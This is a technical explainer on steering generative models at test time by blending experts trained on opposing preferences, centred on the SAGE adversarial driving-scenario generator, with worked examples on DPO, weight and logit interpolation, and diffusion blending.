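# Controlling a generative model at test time by blending experts trained on opposing preferences

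## One dial between two trained experts: the idea and the terms

A generative model is a program that produces new data, such as text, images, computer code or the paths of cars in traffic. Its developers usually decide during training how it will behave. Blending opposed experts leaves part of that decision to the user. Developers train two copies of one model, the experts, towards opposite ends of a trade-off, and the user mixes them with a single number whenever the model runs.

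Someone might want such a control for testing self-driving cars. Much of this testing happens in simulation, and regulators have begun to set terms for it. On 24 June 2026, the United Nations adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles, which require manufacturers to test rigorously (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). Draft guidance to those rules covers ordinary, critical and failure situations, as well as the credibility of simulations (summarised by GlobalAutoRegs). The European Union's regulation on automated driving provides for traffic scenario parameters and criteria for assessing virtual test results (EUR-Lex).

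A tester therefore needs scenes that range from routine to dangerous. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation Through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2025) describes two uses that need different scenes. A stress test may need very extreme ones, while a driving system that learns from simulated traffic needs hard but realistic ones. The paper's generator, SAGE, takes a recorded traffic scene and gives one other car a new path that makes driving harder for the car under test.

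A generator trained only to cause collisions can produce cars that spin on the spot or take turns no vehicle could take. The common remedy is to train on a sum of danger and realism scores in fixed proportions, but the tester must then retrain the generator to get harsher or milder scenarios. SAGE instead trains two experts, one aggressive and one realistic, and averages their weights.

### From a pretrained model to an expert

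Given some context, a generative model assigns probabilities to possible outputs and draws one according to those probabilities. In the driving case, the context is the road map and the recent movements of every vehicle, and the output is a path for one car over the next few seconds. The model's weights are the numbers that determine the probabilities, and training adjusts them. Pretraining does this on a large body of data until the model's outputs resemble the data. Fine-tuning continues training from the pretrained weights. The pretrained model is called the reference model, and a copy of it fine-tuned to favour one side of a trade-off is called an expert.

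Fine-tuning needs a signal of which outputs are better. A reward is a function that scores a finished output. A reward for aggressive driving might give many points for an early collision and a few for a near miss, while a reward for realism might deduct points for violent acceleration. Two experts are opposed when their rewards weight the same two goals in opposite ways.

The training signal is often a comparison instead of a score. A preference pair consists of two outputs for the same context and a label marking the better one, which can come from a person or a reward function. Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) point out in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* that the same two outputs yield one preference pair for each goal, and that the better output may differ between goals. If it never differed, one model could plausibly serve both goals, and a dial would be of little use.

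Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced a way to train on such pairs directly, usually abbreviated to DPO. Write x for the context, y_w for the preferred output and y_l for the rejected one. The model in training is π_θ, and π_ref is the reference model, which stays frozen. The loss, the quantity that training drives down, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right]$$

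Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and 𝔼 is the average over all the pairs. Each fraction compares an output's current probability with its probability before fine-tuning.

When training starts, the expert and the reference model are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, about 0.69. Suppose training then doubles the probability of y_w and halves that of y_l, which multiplies the odds of y_w over y_l by four. With β = 1, the logistic function returns 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22. With β = 0.1, the setting Tsoi and Dönmez use, the loss falls only to about 0.63, and reaching 0.22 would require multiplying the odds by 4^10, roughly a million. The smaller β is, the further an expert can move from the reference model. Each update raises the probability of y_w and lowers that of y_l, and the effect is strongest on pairs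 that the model still ranks the wrong way round.

The formula is derived from an older objective, which is to maximise the reward minus β times a measure of how far the model has drifted from the reference. Under the optimal solution, the probability of each output is the reference model's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Rafailov and colleagues solved this equation for the reward, writing it in terms of the probabilities. They then assumed that the chance of y_w beating y_l is σ of the difference in their rewards (the Bradley–Terry model of comparisons). The rescaling term is the same for both outputs, so it cancels, leaving the loss above. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that this loss still penalises drift implicitly, through π_ref.

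Because of this multiplication, preference training at its exact optimum only reweights what the reference model could already produce. An extreme manoeuvre with a tiny probability can become common if its reward is high enough, but one with zero probability stays at zero.

### The front and the dial

Suppose four scenario generators score (2, 9), (5, 7), (4, 6) and (8, 3) for danger and realism, each out of ten. There is no reason to choose the generator at (4, 6), because the one at (5, 7) beats it on both goals. Among the other three, more danger always comes with less realism. These three form the Pareto front, the set of outcomes where neither goal can improve without making the other worse. A model trained on one fixed mix of the goals gives, at best, one point on the front. The hope is that blending two experts near the ends of the front will give access to the points in between.

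Weight blending takes each weight of one expert and averages it with the corresponding weight of the other:

$$\theta(\lambda) = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_0 + \lambda\,\theta_1$$

θ₀ stands for all the weights of the first expert, θ₁ for those of the second, and λ is the mixing coefficient. In SAGE, λ = 0 gives the realistic expert and λ = 1 the aggressive one. Values between 0 and 1 interpolate. Values below 0 or above 1 extrapolate, which means that they continue the same straight line past one of the experts.

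For example, a toy model multiplies its two weights to get the speed, in metres per second, at which another car cuts in. The realistic expert has weights (0.8, 2.2), and the aggressive expert has weights (1.6, 1.8).

| λ | Blended weights | Speed from the blended model | Blend of the two experts' speeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | (0.4, 2.4) | 0.96 | 1.20 |
| 0 | (0.8, 2.2) | 1.76 | 1.76 |
| 0.5 | (1.2, 2.0) | 2.40 | 2.32 |
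| 1 | (1.6, 1.8) | 2.88 | 2.88 |
| 1.5 | (2.0, 1.6) | 3.20 | 3.44 |
| 4 | (4.0, 0.6) | 2.40 | 6.24 |

Equal steps in λ change the weights by equal amounts but the car's speed by unequal amounts, because the model multiplies the weights together. At λ = 0.5 the weights are halfway between the two experts', but the behaviour is not necessarily half as aggressive. By λ = 4 the effect has reversed, and the car cuts in more slowly than at λ = 1. A real network passes its input through many layers of such multiplications, so researchers speak of a stable range, the values of λ over which behaviour changes predictably and outputs stay well formed.

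The last column of the table shows output blending, which runs both experts and combines their predictions. This is a different operation with different results, and it takes more compute because every expert has to run each time.

Developers can also extrapolate with a preference vector, which is an expert's weights minus the reference model's. If the toy reference model has weights (1.0, 2.0), the aggressive preference vector is (0.6, −0.2). Adding half of this vector to the aggressive expert gives (1.9, 1.7). This is close to the blend at λ = 1.5 but not the same, because the blend also subtracts some of the realistic expert's preference vector. The difference is easy to miss because λ is used for both methods. In *OPDArena* (2026), for instance, λ measures the distance from the base model to a single trained model, so λ above 1 adds more of one preference vector and involves no second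 expert.

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues averaged the weights of models fine-tuned with different training settings in *Model soups* (2022). Later that year, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues added and subtracted the difference between fine-tuned and pretrained weights in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022). In *Rewarded soups* (2023), Rame, Couairon and colleagues fine-tuned each copy of a model on a different reward and left the mixing proportions to be chosen after training. Nie and colleagues applied the idea to driving scenarios in SAGE, presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026.

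All of this depends on the two experts starting from the same weights. When models are fine-tuned from the same starting weights, performance often stays high along the straight line between them in weight space, a finding called linear mode connectivity. Rame and colleagues note that it fails for networks trained from scratch, and they credit pretraining with keeping the fine-tuned copies close together.

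Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, add two more conditions. They train one copy of a program-writing model on strict tests that slow programs fail and another on loose tests that slow programs pass. They argue that the copies should differ along one interpretable axis and that everything else in training should stay fixed. Otherwise, moving from one copy to the other changes several things at once, and nobody can tell which of them λ is increasing.

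### Two meanings of "outside the training distribution"

People often describe extrapolation as taking a model outside its training distribution. This can refer to the model's weights or to its outputs, and we can't draw conclusions about the outputs from evidence about the weights.

A blend's weights are untrained in the sense that training practically never passes through them, however mild the blend's setting. Zheng and colleagues describe their extrapolated models as checkpoints (saved sets of weights) "that no single RL run produces", where RL is reinforcement learning, the method that trained their experts. The same is true at λ = 0.5. Tsoi and Dönmez blend only between trained neighbours and still call the procedure a heuristic, because nobody evaluates the training objective for the target mix and so there is no guarantee that the blend behaves like a model trained for it.

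The training distribution is the range of outputs that the training data made likely, along with their frequencies. An output lies outside it if the data made that output improbable. *Active Flow Expansion for Out-of-Distribution Discovery* (Lee, De Santi and colleagues, 2026), which works on molecules and proteins, draws the boundary with a threshold. It defines a model's generable set as every output whose probability density under the model is at least some small value τ. The threshold matters because a model may give almost any output a probability slightly above zero, and most of those outputs will never appear in a sample of practical size.

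Lee and colleagues also separate the generable set from the set of valid designs, those that obey the rules of the domain. Many valid molecules lie outside what a pretrained model will generate. Similarly, in traffic, a low probability doesn't distinguish a rare but possible maneuver, such as swerving across two lanes to catch an exit, from an impossible one, such as a car rotating on the spot.

Nie and colleagues respect this distinction when they contrast statistically rare scenes with physically implausible ones. But they also call the scenes they expect from extrapolated weights "out-of-distribution". This claim about outputs needs to be checked against the outputs themselves, because new weights may still produce ordinary traffic. Even without blending, a single expert can make a rare manoeuvre common if its training rewarded that manoeuvre.

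Interpolation and extrapolation also have a separate meaning, for data, that is easy to confuse with the one used here. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) say a sample interpolates if it falls inside the convex hull of the dataset, the smallest convex shape that contains every data point. They argue that this almost never happens in more than about 100 dimensions, so by their definition a model extrapolates nearly all the time, whatever value of λ the user chooses.

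### What different kinds of evidence can show

Some of the support for blending comes from mathematical derivations. These show how good a blend must be, given an assumption about how rewards change as the weights change. Nie and colleagues assume for their main bound that, near the experts, each reward curves smoothly down from a peak. The bound holds where this assumption does, and only measurement can show whether a real network comes close to meeting it.

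The most direct way to test the dial is to set λ to a series of values, generate outputs at each, and score them on both goals. If the scores change smoothly and steadily with λ, that is good evidence that the dial controls the scores, but weaker evidence that it controls what people care about, because the scores often come from the same reward functions used to train the experts, as several of SAGE's do.

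A blend can respond smoothly to λ and still perform worse than a model trained directly for the same mix. At λ = 0.5, for example, it might be both less dangerous and less realistic than a model trained for an even mix. Checking this requires training that second model. Tsoi and Dönmez compare directly trained models with blends of their neighbours and with the nearest model already trained. Rame and colleagues also compare blending with retraining, holding the rest of the procedure constant, because the true Pareto front of a large model is unknown.

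Extrapolation experiments move λ outwards until the model's output breaks down, so they need a way to distinguish a stronger trait from a damaged model. Zheng and colleagues sort failed programs into those that run out of time or memory, those that give a wrong answer, and output that is not a readable program. A jump in unreadable output means that λ has left the stable range.

Nie and colleagues check whether SAGE's extreme outputs are useful by training a driving system on its scenes and then testing that system on scenes from other generators. This is a harder test than a high collision count, since a generator can cause any number of collisions with cars that move in ways no real car can.

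## Training two experts on opposed rewards and averaging their weights

Nie and colleagues built SAGE on DenseTNT, a network already trained to predict ordinary traffic by imitating recorded human driving. DenseTNT takes a road map and one second of recorded movement and predicts where a vehicle will go next. It scores many possible destinations on the map, then works out paths to the promising ones and gives each path a confidence score. Fine-tuning treats these confidence scores as the probabilities that the DPO loss compares.

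Nie and colleagues used pretrained DenseTNT weights released by the developers of CAT, an earlier scenario generator, and changed one step. DenseTNT normally discards near-duplicate paths before returning its output, but training signals can't pass backwards through that filter, so SAGE takes the highest-scoring paths directly. The scenes come from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of real traffic recordings. Nie and colleagues kept 370 of the 500 scenes used in CAT's experiments, dropping those where the car chosen as the adversary had too short a recorded path or already crossed a map boundary.

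### Scoring danger and realism

The adversarial reward compares the adversary's new path with the recorded path of the car under test:

$$R_{\text{adv}} = \begin{cases} 10\,(1 - t_{\text{coll}}/T) & \text{if the two cars collide} \\ e^{-0.2\,d_{\min}} & \text{if they do not} \end{cases}$$

T is the length of the path in time steps, t_coll is the first step at which the cars' outlines overlap, and d_min is the smallest distance between their centres. A collision a quarter of the way through the path scores 7.5, and a near miss with the centres three metres apart scores 0.55. However, a collision in the last twentieth of the path scores at most 0.5, which is less than that near miss.

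The realism penalty uses a function that stays close to zero while a quantity x is well below a threshold c and then rises almost in step with the excess:

$$S(x, c) = \log\left(1 + e^{|x| - c}\right)$$

The penalty has one part for harsh motion and one for odd behaviour:

$$P_{\text{kin}} = \frac{5}{T}\sum_t \left[S(a_t, 7) + S(b_t, 6) + S(\omega_t, 0.8)\right]$$

$$P_{\text{beh}} = 5\,S(\Delta\psi, \pi) + \frac{3}{T}\sum_t \frac{|\omega_t|}{s_t + \epsilon}$$

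Here, a is the acceleration along the direction of travel, b is the sideways acceleration (both in m/s²), ω is the turning rate in radians per second, s is the speed, Δψ is the total change of heading, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. P_real is the sum of the two parts.

The last term is meant to penalize cars that spin on the spot. For a car that turns at 0.5 radians per second throughout, it adds 0.15 to the penalty at 10 m/s, but about 15 at 0.1 m/s. A car that drives straight at constant speed still gets a penalty of about 2.1, mostly because the turning threshold is so low that S is well above zero even when ω is zero. This does no harm in training, since the constant cancels when two paths are compared.

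### From 32 paths to preference pairs

For each scene, the model in training produces 32 candidate paths. The program first checks each one against the map. A path fails if the car's outline touches a road edge or another impassable line at any moment, or if the car hits a stationary or nearly stationary vehicle. The program then scores the paths with the reward of the expert in training:

- aggressive expert: 0.9 R_adv − 0.1 P_real
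- realistic expert: 0.1 R_adv − 0.9 P_real

Four invented paths show what follows.

| Path | Passes the map check | R_adv | P_real | Aggressive expert's reward | Realistic expert's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: violent swerve, early collision | yes | 7.5 | 8.0 | 5.95 | −6.45 |
| B: smooth cut-in, late collision | yes | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.45 | −1.95 |
| C: stays in lane, near miss | yes | 0.5 | 2.1 | 0.24 | −1.84 |
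| D: cuts across the kerb, very early collision | no | 9.0 | 2.5 | 7.85 | −1.35 |

Any path that passes the map check is preferred to any path that fails it, so A, B and C are all preferred to D, although D has the highest reward in both columns. Between two paths that pass, one is preferred only if its reward is higher by more than 0.2. The aggressive expert learns to prefer A to B and B to C. The realistic expert learns to prefer both B and C to A, but B and C don't form a training pair for it because they differ by only 0.11 under its reward.

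Thirty-two paths could form 496 pairs, but SAGE keeps at most eight per scene. Nie and colleagues found that the model learned more slowly and less steadily with the simpler method of pairing only the best path with the worst. In their tests of different margins, training went worst with no margin, which let trivial differences count as preferences. Margins between 0.2 and 1.0 worked about equally well, and a margin of 2.0 did slightly worse because it excluded too many pairs.

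The loss is the DPO loss from the previous section, averaged over all the pairs. Nie and colleagues call the whole procedure hierarchical group-based preference optimization, or HGPO. They set β to 0.05, which ties the expert only loosely to the reference model. Training each expert takes 200 passes over the 370 scenes, one scene per step, for 74,000 steps in all. They describe this as offline training, but their pseudocode samples new candidates from the current model on every pass, so the pairs change as the expert improves.

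### Why each expert keeps a tenth of the other goal

Each expert is trained mainly on its own goal, danger or realism, with a small weight on the other. Training each on one goal alone would be simpler, but Nie and colleagues argue that the small weight prepares both experts for the trade-off they will later span. Suppose two paths collide at the same moment, one smoothly with a realism penalty of 2.5 and one violently with a penalty of 8. Under a reward for danger alone, they score equally and form no preference pair. With a weight of 0.1 on realism, their rewards differ by 0.55, which exceeds the margin required for a pair, so the aggressive expert learns to prefer the smooth collision.

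The share is so small that some differences between paths can't form a pair. For the aggressive expert, penalties that differ by less than 2 points can't form a pair on their own. For the realistic expert, a near miss counts for at most 1 point before weighting and 0.1 after it, which is below the margin. Among equally realistic paths, the realistic expert therefore learns to prefer danger only when at least one of them ends in a collision.

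Keeping the share also makes both experts less extreme than they could be. Someone who cares only about danger therefore cannot use interpolation to reach an expert trained only on danger. The mathematics of blending, covered later, gives another reason to accept this limit.

Nie and colleagues tested the realism term and the map condition in the same set of ablations (experiments that remove one component at a time). The adversary faced a car that replayed its recorded path, and SAGE ran at its most aggressive setting.

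| Version | Collisions | Adversarial reward | Behaviour penalty | Motion penalty | Line-crossing penalty | Object-crash penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SAGE | 76.15% | 4.121 | 1.429 | 2.479 | 1.084 | 0.731 |
| No realism penalty | 77.78% | 4.308 | 1.966 | 3.077 | 1.762 | 0.705 |
| No map condition | 66.40% | 3.841 | 1.580 | 2.665 | 11.65 | 3.848 |
| Map as a weighted penalty | 78.05% | 4.115 | 1.438 | 2.411 | 1.491 | 1.165 |

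Removing the realism penalty from SAGE raised the share of scenes with collisions by 1.6 percentage points and clearly worsened both realism scores. On these figures, the penalty's one-tenth share makes scenes a good deal more plausible and only slightly less dangerous.

### Why the map is a condition

Nie and colleagues object to keeping cars on the road by subtracting a third term from the reward. With such a penalty, a path through a building would still score highest if it led to an early enough collision, as D would in the example above unless the penalty were large. They regard such a path as invalid, however dangerous it is. By contrast, a tester may reasonably want more danger at the expense of realism, or the reverse.

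The ablation strongly supports having some kind of map term. Without one, the line-crossing penalty rises from 1.084 to 11.65, and the share of candidates that pass the map check falls sharply during training as the model learns to take shortcuts off the road. The adversary also causes fewer collisions without the term.

The evidence for using a condition rather than a penalty is weaker. The version with a weighted penalty caused slightly more collisions than full SAGE and had almost the same realism scores. Its line-crossing penalty was 1.491. The paper's settings list a penalty of 50 for crossing a solid line and 10 for hitting an object. If each offending scene is penalized once, which fits the figures, full SAGE crossed a line in about 2% of scenes and hit an object in 7%. These rates were 3% and 12% with the weighted penalty, and 23% and 38% with no map term. The condition therefore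 helps, mainly with objects, but most of the improvement comes from including the map in any form. The comparison has no error ranges, and Nie and colleagues generated the scored scenarios from the same 370 scenes they used for fine-tuning.

The condition is also less strict than its name suggests, because it only determines which path is preferred in each training pair. The trained model can still produce bad paths, and only about 90% of its candidates pass the map check.

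### The user's preference acts twice

Once both experts exist, SAGE blends them with the weight average introduced earlier, here θ(λ) = (1−λ)θ_real + λθ_adv. The blend does not produce the final scenario by itself, however. The user states a preference μ between 0 and 1, and λ depends on it, although the paper gives no formula for the link. The blended network then proposes a set of candidate paths, and SAGE picks the one with the highest value of

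$$R_\mu = \mu R_{\text{adv}} - (1-\mu) P_{\text{real}}$$

The preference therefore changes both the network that generates the candidates and the rule that chooses among them. The rule alone can control how aggressive the scenarios are, even without any blending of weights. Suppose the network always generates A, B and C from the table of invented paths. The rule picks C at μ = 0, B at μ = 0.5 and A at μ = 1, so the scenarios get steadily more aggressive as μ increases.

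If the network also proposes D, the rule selects it at both μ = 0.5 and μ = 1, because the published formula has no map term. Unless the software filters the candidates again, only the training condition excludes such paths.

Choosing among the candidates also aims the adversary at the car under test, which λ can't do because blending only makes the adversary more aggressive in general. DenseTNT's inputs include the map and the vehicles' past movements, but not where the car under test is about to go, which the adversarial reward depends on. In evaluation, Nie and colleagues therefore record the driving system's path through the unmodified scene, choose the candidate that scores best against that recording, and run the scene again with the adversary in place.

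The ablations remove the map condition or the realism penalty, replace HGPO with standard DPO, vary the margin, and train separate models for fixed mixes of the goals. None changes λ or μ while holding the other fixed, so they don't separate the effect of blending from the effect of choosing. The closest comparison is with CAT, which draws its candidates from the same pretrained DenseTNT and picks the one most likely to collide, with no fine-tuning. CAT hits the replaying car in 94.85% of scenes, more often than SAGE does at its most aggressive, so choosing alone can produce a high collision rate. But CAT ignores realism, so this result doesn't show what SAGE's own selection rule would achieve with unmodified weights. A small grid of runs with λ and μ set independently would separate the two effects. Until then, a smooth response from SAGE is evidence for blending and choosing combined.

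### Experts from examples of two extremes

Opposed experts can be trained without a reward function. In *Continuous Language Model Interpolation for Dynamic and Controllable Text Generation*, Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis (2024) fine-tuned two copies of Llama 2, a language model with seven billion weights, for each of five aspects of style: simplicity, formality, politeness, sentiment and humour. One copy trained on text from one extreme of the style, such as formal answers, and the other on text from the opposite extreme. This supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the example texts, so it needs no scores, rejected outputs or rule for comparing two outputs. Neither expert is trained partly towards the opposite goal.

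They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the pretrained weights and learns a small correction to them. The correction to each weight matrix is the product of two thin matrices, B and A. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and a rank of 32, the setting they used, the method trains about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. With the formal expert's correction written as B₁A₁ and the informal expert's as B₀A₀, the blend is

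$$\theta(\lambda) = \theta_{\text{ref}} + (1-\lambda)\,B_0A_0 + \lambda\,B_1A_1$$

This is the same linear interpolation that SAGE uses, because both experts include θ_ref and their blending coefficients add up to one. The formula averages the products BA, so averaging the Bs and the As separately and then multiplying would give a different model.

A user can set all five styles at once by averaging the five blended models, built from ten experts, using a second set of weights that add up to one. In a revised version of the paper, *Continuous Language Model Interpolation Yields Dynamic and Controllable Text Generation* (2025), Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis say they aim to understand how blends behave rather than to find the one that scores best.

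### Experts from a loose and a strict test

The loose and strict tests that Zheng and colleagues used differ in the length of the inputs they count. The models write solutions to competitive programming problems, and each problem comes with test inputs of many lengths. The reward for a program y is

$$R_k(y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y \text{ passes every test with input length below } 10^k \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

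Each k from 2 to 6 has its own model, and one more model was trained with the reward R_∞, which requires a program to pass every test. At k = 2, the reward counts only tests with inputs shorter than 100 characters. A program that compares every pair of items needs about 10,000 steps for 100 items, which is fast, but about a trillion for a million items. The k = 2 reward therefore accepts many slow programs that R_∞ rejects.

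Zheng and colleagues trained the models with reinforcement learning. For each problem, a model wrote 16 programs, and training made the successful ones more likely and the unsuccessful ones less likely. Training skipped problems on which all 16 programs got the same result, because the model could learn nothing from them. SAGE also compares a group of outputs for the same context, but its loss uses a frozen reference model, whereas Zheng and colleagues used no reference model and no penalty for drifting from the starting model. Their method also takes much more compute. One training run of the 32-billion-weight model that reasons without tools took about 44 hours on 256 high-end graphics processors.

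These experts are less directly opposed than SAGE's. In the driving example, the aggressive reward ranks A above B and the realistic reward ranks B above A. The loose and strict tests never rank two programs in opposite orders, since any program that passes all the tests also passes the short ones. One model could therefore, in principle, do as well as possible on both. However, on problems near the limit of the model's ability, the strict expert wrote fewer slow programs but more wrong ones. This trade-off came from training, and Zheng and colleagues had to discover it by experiment.

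They also had evidence for varying input length rather than just adding tests, which does little to discourage slow programs if all the tests are short. They compared two collections of problems, one with more tests and the other with fewer tests but a much wider range of input lengths. After training on the first, 28.9% of the model's programs for hard problems ran out of time or memory, compared with 15.8% after training on the second.

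### A shared start and a single difference

Zheng and colleagues require that experts start from the same model and differ along only one axis. In one of their settings, the model could run code while it worked, but the starting model didn't reliably use the tool for this. To meet their condition, they taught it to do so in two preliminary rounds of training before copying it to train the experts. If each expert had learned to use the tool during its own run, the experts might have learned it to different degrees, and changing λ would then have changed skill with the tool as well as the preference for fast code.

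SAGE meets the condition fairly well. Both experts start from the same DenseTNT weights and train on the same scenes with the same settings. Only the reward weights are swapped between them.

In the style study, the two experts for each of formality, politeness, sentiment and humour trained on text from the same dataset, split by label. The simple and complex experts trained on different datasets. The simple one used TinyStories, a set of very simple stories, and the complex one used chapters of novels. Those texts differ in subject, period and plot as well as in difficulty. Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis found that the corrections learned by these two experts had less in common than those of any other opposed pair, and they suspect the separate datasets are the reason.

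Any weight change that both experts share is present in full at every λ, because λ and 1 − λ add up to one. A change that only one expert learned grows or shrinks with λ. A user who changes λ to adjust the text's simplicity may therefore also make its content more like TinyStories or more like the novels.

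## Blending the experts' predictions instead of their weights

Output blending combines the experts' predictions, usually at each step of generation, and leaves their weights unchanged. The experts can differ in size and starting weights as long as they make predictions about the same things.

### Adding and subtracting next-token scores

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The software turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Adding to a token's logit therefore multiplies its probability, apart from the effect of the change in that sum.

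Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, used this to make the language model GPT-2 less toxic. They fine-tuned one copy on about 1.4 million non-toxic online comments and another on about 160,000 toxic ones. The toxic copy is an anti-expert, a model that shows an unwanted trait and whose predictions are subtracted. All three models read the same text, and the software draws the next token using the logits

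$$z = z_{\text{base}} + \gamma\,(z_{\text{expert}} - z_{\text{anti}})$$

where γ sets the strength. With γ = 2, the chance that an automatic classifier found at least one toxic text among 25 continuations fell from 52% to 13%.

The subtraction matters a great deal. When the non-toxic expert wrote on its own, the figure was still 46%. A model fine-tuned on online comments learns to write like a commenter, and taking the difference between two such models cancels much of what they share. When Liu and colleagues subtracted the toxic model without adding a non-toxic one, the figure fell to 19%, but the text became much less fluent.

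An opposed pair of experts can steer a model in either direction. Liu and colleagues trained one expert on about 4,000 positive film reviews and another on about 4,000 negative ones. Given neutral openings, the pretrained model wrote positive continuations half the time. The share rose to 94% with γ = 3.2 and fell to 4% with γ = −3.2. A later method, model arithmetic, adds several such differences at once.

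### The reward behind the formula

Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Gradient Guidance for Test-Time Multi-Preference Alignment of Diffusion Models*, derive the formula from the familiar objective of maximising a reward minus a penalty for drift. Their method, CGG, uses three models. The anchor is the model to stay close to, and the other two are a favoured model and an unfavoured one. The reward for an output y is the logarithm of how much likelier y is under the favoured model than under the unfavoured one. The aim is to find the distribution p that maximises

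$$J(p) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\left[\gamma \log\frac{p_{\text{fav}}(y)}{p_{\text{unf}}(y)}\right] - \text{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{anc}})$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(p/p_anc) over outputs drawn from p. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Now define

$$p^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\;p_{\text{anc}}(y)\left(\frac{p_{\text{fav}}(y)}{p_{\text{unf}}(y)}\right)^{\gamma}$$

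where Z rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. Substituting this into the objective gives J(p) = log Z − KL(p‖p*). Since Z does not depend on p, the objective is highest when the divergence is zero, which happens when p = p*.

The best distribution is therefore the anchor's multiplied by the ratio of the favoured model's probability to the unfavoured model's, with that ratio raised to the power γ. If an output is twice as likely under the favoured model as under the unfavoured one, γ = 1 doubles its weight, γ = 3 multiplies it by eight and γ = −1 halves it. In log-probabilities, this is the DExperts rule, anchor + γ × (favoured − unfavoured).

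To blend two opposed experts, let the first be both the anchor and the unfavoured model, and let the second be the favoured one. Then γ is the mixing coefficient λ, and the result is a geometric blend:

$$p_\lambda(y) \propto p_0(y)^{1-\lambda}\,p_1(y)^{\lambda}$$

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, arrived at this blend from the experts' training. Suppose each expert is the exact optimum for its own reward, R₀ or R₁, with the same drift penalty β. Inserting the formula for that optimum, the one behind DPO, into the blend gives

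$$p_\lambda(y) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\left(\frac{(1-\lambda)R_0(y) + \lambda R_1(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

This is the exact optimum for the mixed reward, so the blend would match a model retrained for that mix.

Real experts fall short of their optima, and Shi and colleagues bound the resulting loss. Let L be the largest gap between an expert's log-probabilities and those of its optimum, and let C limit how far the experts and their optima are from the reference model. The blend then loses at most 2e^C·L in reward minus drift penalty. With L = 0.1, the bound is 0.54 for C = 1 but 4.0 for C = 3, so it guarantees little for experts that have moved far from the reference model.

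Shi and colleagues' method, multi-objective decoding, picks the token with the highest blended score at each step. The models must divide text into the same tokens, but they can differ in size. In one experiment, the researchers combined two models of 13 billion parameters with one of seven billion. The mixing weights must add up to one, but some can be negative.

### How a ratio can promote a rare token

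The table shows two invented experts choosing the next token. Expert A is the first expert, so the even blend has λ = 0.5 and A²/B has λ = −1.

| Token | Expert A | Expert B | Even geometric blend | Extrapolation, A²/B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.81 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| Rare | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.045 |

For the even blend, the square roots of A × B for the first three tokens are 0.346, 0.300 and 0.224. Dividing by their total gives 0.40, 0.34 and 0.26. The rare token remains unlikely because a geometric blend between two experts can't give a high probability to a token to which both assign a very low probability.

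Extrapolation removes this protection. The rare token is 100 times likelier under A than under B, so its weight becomes 0.001 × 100 = 0.1. The first token's weight is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. After rescaling, the rare token has a probability of about 4.5%, 45 times its probability under A.

That might be what the user wants if the token is typical of A's style but seldom useful. It might also be an error, because a model has few examples from which to learn a probability as small as 0.00001. A ratio of 100 between two such probabilities may be mostly noise, and the formula amplifies noise and real preferences alike.

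Liu and colleagues guard against this by shortening the list of tokens before applying the formula. In their main experiments, they keep only the smallest set of tokens that makes up 90% of the pretrained model's probability. If A were the pretrained model, only the first two tokens would remain. This keeps out strange tokens, but it also limits how far extrapolation can go, since the blend can never choose a token to which the pretrained model assigns a low probability.

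### From single tokens to whole responses

Each model gives a probability for every possible next token, so the software can multiply, divide and rescale these probabilities to calculate the blend for a single token exactly. Calculating each token's blend exactly doesn't make the blend exact for a whole response.

Suppose A and B both open with either X or Y, each with probability 0.5. After X, they agree completely on how to continue. After Y, there are two possible continuations; A assigns them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, while B assigns them 0.1 and 0.9. An even geometric blend of whole responses opens with X 62.5% of the time, because the disagreement after Y lowers the blended probability of both responses that begin with Y. Blending token by token opens with X 50% of the time, because the first step uses only the probabilities of the first token and not the later disagreement.

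Shi and colleagues derive their rule for whole responses but apply it token by token, which they acknowledge may make the results worse.

### Blending directions in a diffusion model

A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each step. At every step the network's prediction amounts to a direction in which to change the noisy image. This direction, the score, is the one in which the logarithm of the probability density rises fastest. Taking the gradient of the logarithm of p* removes log Z, which is the same for every image, and leaves

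$$s = s_{\text{anc}} + \gamma\,(s_{\text{fav}} - s_{\text{unf}})$$

*Diffusion Blend* (Cheng, Doudi and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes copies of the image generator Stable Diffusion on different rewards, such as how well an image matches its prompt and how attractive it looks. During generation, it averages the directions the copies predict, in proportions the user chooses. A second version blends one fine-tuned model with the pretrained one to control how far the result drifts from the pretrained model.

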